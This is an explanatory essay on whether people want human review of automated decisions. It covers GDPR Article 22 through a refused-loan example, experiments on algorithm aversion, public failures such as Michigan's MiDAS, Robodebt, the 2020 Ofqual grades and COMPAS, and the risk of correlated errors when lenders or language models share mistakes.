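Under Article 22, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to make an automated decision must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The right to contest is mainly for correcting mistakes. The right to express a view also serves procedural justice, because people have it even if they have no new facts to offer. Human intervention serves both purposes. If a law authorises the decision, as it might for detecting tax evasion, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" and does not list the three rights. The regulators thought such laws should include them too, but the binding text is weakest in these cases, where the state may be making the decision and the person cannot go to a competitor.

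The GDPR addresses accuracy mostly in recital 71. The recital, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, calls on organisations to correct factors that cause inaccuracies, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects. The first two aims fit the error-rate explanation, and the third fits the error-type explanation. The recital also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 omits.

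### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks an online bank to lend her €8,000, and software analyses her income and payment history and refuses her within seconds. No employee influenced the decision, and recital 71 names this kind of refusal as significant. The regulators read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so the bank needs an exception even if she never complains. This reading protects people who do not know that a computer turned them down and so would not know to object.

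The bank will probably say the decision was necessary for a contract. In its advice to companies, the European Commission gives an online loan application as an example, but says "necessary" means there is no other way to achieve the same goal. A bank with a few dozen applications a week would struggle to show that. If no exception applies, the refusal is unlawful even if the woman would certainly have defaulted. A proposed rewrite of Article 22 would loosen the rules, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears automated decisions could become the default in lending.

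If the exception does apply, the bank must tell her about the system's logic and her rights, and she can ask for a person to review the decision. Under the guidance, the reviewer should be able to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything she adds. Suppose the software refused her because of two missed payments. If they belong to someone with the same name, the reviewer corrects the file and the loan may go through. If they are hers but date from a month in hospital, the reviewer has to judge whether they still predict anything, a harder version of Meehl's broken-leg problem. If she has no such excuse and only wants to explain how much the loan matters to her, Article 22 still lets her contest the decision. The reviewer must consider what she says but may still refuse the loan.

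The Commission advises an online bank to review the algorithm's decision before communicating it to the client. Article 22 does not clearly require this, and the guidance describes a lender that gives rejected applicants a contact for requesting a second look. If an employee properly reviewed every refusal beforehand, the decision would no longer be solely automated. The applicant would then lose her right under Article 22 to ask for a person afterwards, even though the employee might never have heard from her.

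### Contesting a correct decision

Article 22 applies to decisions made without a person, however accurate they are. Lender C, the imaginary bank that never misjudges who will repay, would have to give its customers access to a human. The article would not cover a loan officer who was wrong half the time. It also has no exemption for systems that have proved more accurate than people. We would expect one if lawmakers had cared only about accuracy and known of Meehl's results.

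But lawmakers may not have known of them. A lawmaker who assumed that people catch a computer's mistakes could have written the same article purely to reduce errors, especially since a reviewer's presence is easier to check than an error rate. So the wording supports the values explanation but doesn't prove it. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) finds that accuracy and dignity were both among the motives for the right, and concludes that it has failed to achieve any of them.

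The right to contest a decision, at least, seems to presuppose that the decision could be wrong. But it is often unclear what would make a prediction wrong. In an example from the 2018 guidance, a computer at a doctor's surgery places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The regulators point out that this profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never gets the disease, since it states only a probability. The patient may still add a statement to the record, perhaps based on a more advanced test.

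A credit score works the same way. If a bank gives the woman a 20% chance of default, the fact that she would have repaid doesn't make the score wrong, because four out of five people with that score should repay. She can dispute the data or the group the software put her in, or say that it ignored something important. She can also accept the 20% and argue that a bank should lend at that level of risk. So the right leaves room for arguments about values as well as errors. The bank's reviewer may not have to take an argument about values seriously, though, since "all the relevant data" may not include an opinion about the bank's lending policy.

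### Why the United States went another way

In *The right to a human in the loop*, the communication scholar Meg Leta Jones (2017) attributes the difference between Europe and the United States to how their laws viewed automation. European law treated automated processing as a threat to the dignity of the person whose data was processed, and responded by putting a human in the loop. American law encouraged full automation because it treated computers as fair and objective. In the American view, adding a person brings back the arbitrariness the computer removed, much as Dawes thought that an interview makes admissions less fair.

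The "safe harbor" agreement that the EU and the United States concluded in 2000 supports Jones's account. It set conditions for sending Europeans' personal data to America, but Bygrave noted that it did not include the principle of Article 15. Since then, Huq (2020) writes in *A Right to a Human Decision*, American law has been moving in the European direction, especially in criminal justice, although no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* also cites a Chinese law of 2021 that lets people reject solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and a Council of Europe treaty of 2018, Convention 108+, that entitles people to have their views considered before such a decision. The treaty's entitlement is close to what the Commission wanted in 1990, when it worried about people losing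 their say.

Jones's explanation of why lawmakers wrote different rules is weak evidence of what the people under those rules wanted. Americans might want a human as often as Europeans do, even without a law that gives them one. In an earlier article, Jones also criticised laws that focus on the automation itself, arguing that people and machines depend on each other and that humans will always be in the loop somewhere. For the refused loan, one of those humans is whoever set the cut-off score. That person probably influenced the outcome more than the employee who reviews it, but the applicant is more likely to reach the employee.

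## Experiments on how people react when a machine errs, 2002–2025

Since the early 2000s, psychologists have run experiments in which people choose between a machine and a person, often after watching the machine make mistakes. The participants nearly always decide whether to rely on a machine for a task of their own, as a loan officer might. Their choices are therefore only indirect evidence of what people like loan applicants want when a decision is about them.

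### Expecting a machine to be perfect

The early studies were of automated aids, which advise or warn someone doing a job such as flying a plane or reading a scan. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments, with nearly 275 students, that compared how much people rely on automated aids and on other people in a visual detection task. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and other colleagues showed students slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked them to say, with the help of an automated aid, whether the slides showed a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but they lost trust in it after seeing it make errors.

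People lose trust in a human helper more slowly than in a machine. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviewed 118 studies of how people deal with machines, including some that compared human and machine helpers. In one, people trusted the machine more at first but soon preferred the person after seeing the machine fail. Another found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of the machine more than their use of the human adviser.

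A common explanation is that people expect machines, but not colleagues, to be flawless, so a single error is enough to disprove what they believed about the machine. Researchers call this expectation a "perfect automation" schema, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests that it may be why people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is.

A sharp loss of trust can therefore be reasonable, given what the person expected. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that an aid is perfect and a 10% chance that it is right only 70% of the time. The user expects it to be right 97% of the time. A single error rules out perfection, and the estimate falls to 70%. The same user thinks a colleague is equally likely to be right 90% or 70% of the time, and so expects 80%. One error from the colleague makes the 70% figure three times as likely as the 90% figure,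 and the estimate falls only to 75%. The user now prefers the colleague because of expecting too much of the aid at the start, not because of any dislike of machines.

Distrust is not always harmful, either. According to research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may leave people worse off than no aid.

### Mistakes on easy cases

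In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson ran two experiments that tested whether people care which cases a machine gets wrong, and not only how often it errs. Participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. Some targets were easy to see and others were difficult. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both kinds. The researchers also varied whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

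In both experiments, people whose aid made mistakes on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, so in this task the type of mistake mattered less than whether a person would have made it.

In the first experiment, the people whose aid failed on easy trials also distrusted it on difficult ones, which was a mistake because it missed no difficult targets. They seem to have judged the aid as they would a person. A radiologist who overlooks an obvious fracture will probably overlook a faint one too, but a machine may fail on easy cases and still succeed on hard ones. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust in automation, gives a simpler explanation, which is that errors stand out more when the task is easy. It also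 describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure people experience has a lasting influence on how they deal with the system.

These aids differ in a similar way to two of the imaginary lenders, A, which wrongly refuses borderline applicants, and B, which wrongly refuses obviously strong ones. The error-type explanation predicts that people will want a human more at B, and the 2006 results support it. The results also suggest a risk that a reviewer who has seen B turn down several excellent applicants will start overruling it on borderline files too, where B might be more accurate than the reviewer.

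### Betting on a forecaster

In these experiments, people worked alongside an aid. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants bet money on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The paper starts from the observation that most drivers who take a bad detour on their own judgement think little of it, but many would hesitate to use a satnav again if it had sent them the same way.

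In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They received real information about past applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how well each had done relative to classmates, as a percentile. They also learned that analysts had built a model using the same information from the records of hundreds of past students.

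The researchers then divided the participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the results. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's next to them, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's to determine their bonus for ten further applicants, and could not switch or mix the two. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

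The other studies varied this design. In two of them, with 410 and 1,036 participants, people predicted how each US state ranked in the number of departing airline passengers. In another, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and an earlier participant's, instead of their own. The remaining study, with 206 participants, changed how the bonus worked.

The model was always more accurate than the participants. In the first study, participants were off by about 27 percentiles on average and the model by about 22. In the larger airline study, participants were off by 8.3 ranks and the model by 4.3. But in all four studies with several groups, people who had seen how both the human and the model performed were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 40 percentage points in the first study and about 15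 in the larger airline study, where the model's lead was easier to see.

Across the five studies, 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it forecast, although in the smaller airline study that difference was not statistically significant.

Seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies. In the first, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.0 to 3.2 among those who had not seen it perform and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human forecaster's larger errors lowered confidence in the human only in the one study where the human was someone other than the participant. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

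The larger airline study also measured how close to perfect people expected the model to be. People with no practice round thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would get 17. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. Watching the model lowered people's expectations, because they had started far too high, but people still expected it to get 15 or 16 right.

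More people would have bet on the model, however, if they had followed their own beliefs about accuracy. On average, those who had seen both forecasters in this study guessed that the model was off by 6.5 ranks and they themselves by 8.3. They also thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among all participants who thought so, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The error-rate explanation accounts for much of the drop in confidence, but not for why some people who thought the model was more accurate still bet against it.

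Participants who compared themselves with the model said it was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. They thought people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. When the forecasts were about business students, but not when they were about states, they also thought people were better at spotting exceptions and treating each case individually. The belief about exceptions resembles Meehl's broken-leg argument. A forecaster who notices exceptions and learns might deserve a second chance after an error that a fixed formula would repeat.

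People bet a dollar on airline statistics, a task that put no one's dignity at stake, so this kind of aversion can be explained without appealing to values. Values may still be a reason for aversion in other decisions. Some participants also avoided the model without having seen it err, so the researchers concluded that aversion must have other causes too.

### A very small say

People may dislike algorithms partly because they cannot step in when something looks wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers tested whether a limited power to step in would make people more willing to use them. In the first study, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, after learning that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a group that had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their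 own, 32% chose the model. The figure rose to 76% in a group that could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% in a group that could overrule the model completely, but for only 10 of the 20 students.

A later study with 816 people shrank the permitted change.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
| --- | --- | --- |
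| None | 47% | – |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles barely improves it when it is typically off by 17.5. The bonus in this study fell by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of average error, so even someone who made the full adjustment in the right direction every time would gain only about 4 cents. People also didn't use all of the adjustment they were allowed. They seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about changing it.

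In the last study, people worked with the model before choosing how to continue. Those who could adjust its forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more tolerant of errors, and more likely to use the model again. Dietvorst and colleagues had found in 2015 how people react to a model's mistakes, and being able to adjust the forecasts therefore also softened that reaction. Adjustments can make forecasts less accurate, but people allowed limited adjustments usually did better than those who had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all.

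The 2018 results are better evidence for letting applicants correct or add to their own file than for putting an employee in the loop. People in the experiment accepted an algorithm once they had a tiny amount of control, but they held that control themselves. In the loan example, a bank employee holds it, and the applicant can only ask the employee to use it. A company might still reduce complaints by offering a review that almost never changes anything, but the experiment didn't test this, and European regulators would call such a review a token gesture.

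### Gambling on a perfect answer

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offered another explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

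Suppose the displeasure an error causes equals the square root of its size. The square root is a convenient example of a curve that flattens as errors grow, but the theory does not depend on it. One forecaster is an algorithm that is always off by 9, and the other is a person who is exactly right half the time and off by 25 the rest.

| | Average error | Average felt cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 9 | √9 = 3 |
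| Human | ½ × 0 + ½ × 25 = 12.5 | ½ × √0 + ½ × √25 = 2.5 |

If the human is exactly right with probability *p*, the human's average felt error is 5 × (1 − *p*), which is below the algorithm's 3 whenever *p* is above 40%. The human's average actual error is 25 × (1 − *p*), which is below the algorithm's 9 only when *p* is above 64%. When *p* is between 40% and 64%, someone who goes by felt error will choose the human, even though the algorithm is more accurate on average.

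The theory also predicts that people will reject algorithms more often when the outcome is hard to predict. If the algorithm in the example were always off by only 4, its felt cost would be 2 and it would beat the human. But in an uncertain field such as investment, even the best possible algorithm is rarely close to perfect. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes experiments in which participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best available strategy. As the researchers made the task more uncertain, more people chose their own predictions, including some who recognised that the algorithm did better on average. In another experiment, people paid extra for a forecasting model that was more likely to be exactly right, although its average performance and expected earnings were no better.

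In a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst and Bharti therefore doubt that people will accept algorithms in such fields once the technology improves. But Dietvorst thinks people may give more credit to a system that learns than to a fixed formula, because they can imagine the system becoming nearly perfect.

Diminishing sensitivity is an error-type explanation, because people accept more total error to get a pattern of errors they prefer. Whether this is a mistake depends on the task. A shop manager ordering stock should usually worry most about large misses, which lead to empty shelves or a full warehouse. But when a near miss is as useless as a wild one, as in guessing a safe's combination, it makes sense to choose the person or algorithm most likely to be exactly right.

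The theory does not fit the 2015 airline study, in which many people bet on themselves even though they thought the model was more likely to be perfect. It also explains little about yes-or-no decisions. A bank that decides whether to lend is either right or wrong, so if all mistakes feel equally bad, the forecaster with the lower error rate is also the one whose mistakes feel less bad in total, whatever the shape of the curve. Diminishing sensitivity could matter for a credit limit or the length of a prison sentence, which can be wrong by a little or a lot, but it does not explain why someone would want a person to review a refusal.

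Another study from Chicago Booth may apply more widely. Participants believed an algorithm would forecast better than humans, but when told that the algorithm did not usually meet the performance goal they had set, they stuck with human forecasting. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than human judgement. An applicant who objects that a bank's software is wrong 10% of the time may be doing the same if they don't know how often the bank's employees are wrong.

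### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite preference. *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, reports six in which people received advice on questions with numerical answers, such as how popular a song would become or how attracted one person would be to another. Researchers often measure the influence of advice by how far people move towards it. If someone guesses that a man weighs 160 pounds, hears the advice "180" and settles on 170, they have moved halfway, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues found that people without special expertise followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, a tendency the researchers called algorithm appreciation.

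The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters. The professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This suggests that confidence in one's own judgement partly explains what looks like a dislike of machines. It also fits the 2015 studies, in which people seemed more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves, though that comparison is across separate experiments.

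Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested whether people have a default aversion, meaning that they reject a decision just because a machine made it. They used conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each participant saw a human expert and an algorithm side by side. In the first experiment, each could offer a profit of 3% or 21% on a stock-market investment, and could either give the participant the final say or not. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

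The average of 3.75 was not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. In a second experiment, people had real money to invest, and the average was 4.09. Profit had a large effect in both experiments. Having the final say had a small effect in the first and no measurable effect in the second, where people had only £1 at stake.

In the third experiment, a human expert or an algorithm would choose a romantic match, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. The average was 3.5, a slight but statistically significant preference for the human. Having the final say mattered more to people than accuracy. They clearly preferred whichever option gave them the final say, averaging 5.55 when only the algorithm did and 2.22 when only the human did. When both offered the same control, the average was about 3.1, so some preference for the human remained.

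These results are evidence against an aversion strong enough to override everything else. They are weaker evidence of how much profit matters relative to control, because the comparison depends on the amounts the researchers chose. The difference between 3% and 21% is enormous for an investor, and control might have looked more important if the difference had been between 9% and 10%. Participants also read how well each option performed rather than watching it make mistakes. Schaap and Bosse acknowledge that the well-known earlier studies found aversion under specific conditions and often did not claim that it was a default. Part of the dispute is therefore about how later writers interpreted those studies.

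In a 2024 working paper, Logg and Rachel Schlund propose that differences in method explain the disagreement, with hypothetical questions producing aversion to algorithms and real judgements producing appreciation. This may be true of many surveys, but it cannot explain the 2015 studies, whose participants made real forecasts and lost money by choosing the human. It is still a good reason to be cautious about what people say they prefer. Schaap and Bosse cite 2023 research by Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu, who found that a stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether people used it.

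An average near the middle can also hide a split between people with opposite preferences. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings that people divided about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings. A significant number moved towards the algorithm when they learned more about it, but a significant number of others did not change their minds. Those who still preferred a human may have had reasons other than accuracy, or they may not have believed what the researchers told them.

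### Errors, alternatives and control

Three differences between the experiments account for much of the disagreement.

| Study | Had people seen the machine err? | Who was the human? | Control over the result | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Some had | Oneself, or an earlier participant | None after choosing the model | Fewer chose the model after seeing it |
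| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018 | No, but they knew its average error (first three studies) | Oneself | None, or limited changes | Far more chose the model if they could change it |
| Logg and colleagues, 2019 | No | Usually another person | Full, since the algorithm only advised | More weight on the algorithm's advice |
| Schaap and Bosse, 2025 | No | An expert | Final say or none | No preference for investments, slight preference for a human in dating |

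The evidence about seeing errors is the strongest, because the 2015 studies randomly assigned who saw the model perform and changed nothing else. But Chugunova and Sele mention studies of social robots in which people did not mind the robots' mistakes, or even liked the robots better for making them. They suggest that people may tolerate mistakes more in social tasks than in analytical ones.

Experiments have also randomly varied how much control people have, a factor central to Chugunova and Sele's explanation. They propose that people welcome a machine's help but resist giving up their authority to decide, though they note that relatively few studies support this. In some of their examples, which involve medical and other moral decisions, people object less to a machine that recommends than to one that decides. The £1 experiment shows that control can matter very little when people have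 a clear measure of success and little at stake.

Who the human is matters most when applying these results to people affected by a decision. A loan applicant cannot assess their own application, so the overconfidence that leads forecasters to choose their own forecasts over an algorithm's has no direct equivalent. The alternative to the algorithm is a bank employee whom the applicant has probably never met, and people are more willing to choose an algorithm over a stranger than over themselves. The few experiments on people who receive a machine's decisions have mixed results. In a field experiment that Chugunova and Sele describe, warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba thought an algorithm assigned lists of items to collect more fairly than human managers did. In a laboratory experiment, people doing a tedious task protested more and gave up sooner when a robot gave the instructions.

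Applicants also learn about errors differently from participants in the 2015 studies, who watched a model make 10 or 15 forecasts and saw the correct answer beside each one. A bank's customers never see such a record. They know what the software decided in their own case and perhaps a friend's, and they hear about other cases through the news, which is much more likely to report a mistake than a correct decision.

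## Public failures and errors that repeat across many people, 2013–2025

Between 2013 and 2020, three governments used automated systems that made mistakes large enough to become national or international news. Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Australia demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not legally owe it. England lowered students' exam grades because of the results of earlier students at their schools. In each case, people wrote a simple rule and a computer applied it to everyone.

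### Treating silence as guilt

From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS checked Michigan's unemployment claims for fraud. If it flagged someone, it sent them an online questionnaire, which might ask whether they had intentionally given false information. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the notice did not explain why the person was suspected. Some questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used, and the system failed to send others. Yet failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's summary of the federal appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency had designed the software to settle as many claims as possible without staff.

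The state later reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, of the cases it reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A high error rate is enough to explain anger at a system like this.

Involving staff went with fewer errors, but many fraud accusations were still wrong. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a further review of about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had rechecked so far that year, about half the rate for cases decided without staff. The comparison is rough because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. By the end, the state had reviewed 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and overturned nearly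 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

The agency stopped letting the system make fraud findings in August 2015. Its spokesman told Michigan Public (*State review*, 2016) that trained staff had since investigated every case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information. Claimants had less success holding anyone responsible for the accusations. In 2023, the federal appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

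Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, also demanded money from people who didn't respond. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights, would have an annual income of A$26,000. That averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight they were out of work. Unless people could explain the difference, the government demanded part of their benefits back.

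In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge wrote that it should have been obvious to the officials and ministers in charge that many people on benefits have irregular earnings. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax records and reported income only prompted an investigation. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. According to the Royal Commission into the scheme, in a passage reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Pilots in 2015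 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would calculate most debts by averaging. According to Information Age, the Commission called the removal of human intervention "a key factor" in what went wrong.

People could appeal to a tribunal, which rejected income averaging in numerous cases. The government kept using it anyway, as the judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) pointed out when approving a further A$475 million in compensation. This is a serious limit on human review, because each successful appeal could cancel one person's debt while the rule kept producing the same mistake for everybody else.

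People were also responsible for keeping the rule in place. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that another misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to get automated decisions reviewed, that departments publish their algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider a body to audit them. Experts and auditors could have challenged the averaging rule, which an officer handling a single case could not change.

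### Grades based on earlier students

In 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers gave each A-level student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used the ranking but mostly ignored the grades. Its model set how many of each grade a school would get, based mainly on the school's results in the previous three years and adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in order of rank. If the model allowed a chemistry class two As, the third-ranked student got a B at best, however good their work was. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools because they had more of these classes.

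About 39% of A-level grades, or roughly 280,000, were lower than the teachers' grades, according to Ofqual's figures. The planned appeals process did not let an examiner assess the student's own work. Four days after the results came out, the government gave in and let students use their teachers' grades if those were higher. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although ministers had asked for results close to those of earlier years and the model had produced them.

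It is unclear whether the model made more mistakes than the teachers, because the students never sat the exams. With teachers' grades, the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, so many teachers were probably too generous. But a generous teacher's mistake rarely hurts the student who receives the grade, while the model could lower an excellent student's grade because of the results of students who had left the school years before. Even a student who accepted that the model was accurate on average could object to being graded that way.

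### Who suffers the errors

In 2016, a risk score called COMPAS made the distribution of errors a public issue in the United States. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges can consult it, so there is a human in the loop. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. "Higher risk" here means a medium or high score.

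| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend, but had been labelled higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had been labelled lower risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Labelled higher risk, and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| All predictions that were wrong | 1,337 of 3,696 (36%) | 810 of 2,454 (33%) |

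ProPublica emphasised the false positives in the top row. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. The overall error rates in the bottom row are close, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed this disparity.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because it meant the same thing for both groups. About six in ten people labelled higher risk reoffended, whether they were Black or white. Northpointe argued that the false positive rates differed because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

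Both sides' figures were correct. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a score flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it flags 300 people correctly and 200 wrongly, and those 200 are 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second, it flags 240 correctly and 160 wrongly, and those 160 are 27% of the 600 who do not reoffend. Several research teams proved that a score cannot equalise all of these rates unless the groups reoffend equally often or the predictions are perfect.

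The same arithmetic applies to a judge who predicts without a score. People may also use the same biased information as an algorithm. In a study described in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave 462 people recruited online seven facts about each defendant, such as age and criminal record, but not race. The participants' predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS and showed about the same racial bias. Dressel suspected that criminal records caused the disparity, because Black Americans are more likely to have prior convictions.

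COMPAS's false positives are a reason to want a human only if the human would decide differently. A judge could decide that jailing a harmless person is much worse than releasing a dangerous one, and require stronger evidence before detaining anyone. A programmer could apply the same value judgment by raising the risk score cut-off.

### Refused by every lender

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman ask when an arbitrary decision wrongs somebody. They imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule doesn't help the manager find good employees, but Creel and Hellman argue that an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Unless the employer has broken a promise or discriminated by race or sex, for example, a rejected applicant has had bad luck and can try elsewhere.

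If every employer uses the purple-shoelace rule, an applicant it rejects cannot find work anywhere. Being shut out of all work or credit damages a person's life so much that it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Creel and Hellman add that even a rule that helps employers may not be justified if it shuts people out everywhere, so they object to the repetition more than to the arbitrariness.

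Correlated errors can shut people out like this even if the lenders make no more mistakes in total. Suppose 10,000 good applicants each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 20% of them.

| Lenders that refuse the applicant | Applicants, if errors are independent | Applicants, if all five share one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,277 | 8,000 |
| One | 4,096 | 0 |
| Two | 2,048 | 0 |
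| Three | 512 | 0 |
| Four | 64 | 0 |
| All five | 3 | 2,000 |

Each column has 10,000 wrongful refusals, an average of one per applicant. With a shared model, more people are never refused. But an applicant usually needs only one loan, so the bottom row matters most. It shows that 2,000 people can't get a loan when lenders share a model, compared with three when they use separate models.

This is a reason to want human review even when the reviewers are not especially good at it. Suppose each lender that uses the shared model hires its own reviewers, who reverse half of the wrongful refusals, independently of the reviewers at other lenders. The number of good applicants refused by all five lenders then falls from 2,000 to about 63. The reviewers might also approve some bad loans, which would cost the lenders money. The benefit disappears if the reviewers simply agree with the model.

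Creel and Hellman point out that the second opinion can come from another model instead of a person. Several models are often about equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. A lender could keep a set of such models and pick one at random for each applicant, with little or no loss of accuracy. That would satisfy someone who objects only to being shut out everywhere, but probably not someone who wants a person to hear their case.

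Buying software from different companies may not be enough to prevent repeated errors, because different models can learn the same mistakes from similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but concentrate them on the same people. Some agreement is natural, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably agree on those too.

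### Mistakes unlike human ones

Some people argue that machine errors differ in kind from human errors because they are strange as well as repeated. Schneier and Sanders, who compared the two in 2025, think machines need their own safeguards. One is to ask a language model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which a person would not put up with. This can expose an answer that depends on the wording. It is less useful when the model makes the same mistake every time, and asking a second model may not help if both have learned the same errors. A person is then a valuable check because they are likely to fail on different cases, even if they fail more often.

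The public failures fit only part of this argument. Anybody who understood Robodebt's averaging rule could predict whom it would hurt, and the computer applied the rule as intended, so its errors were not strange in the way a language model's can be. Automation reduced the staff time needed for each accusation and moved the work of checking it to the person accused. An officer who had to telephone people and their employers could get through only so many files, and might have noticed after a few calls that the method was wrong.

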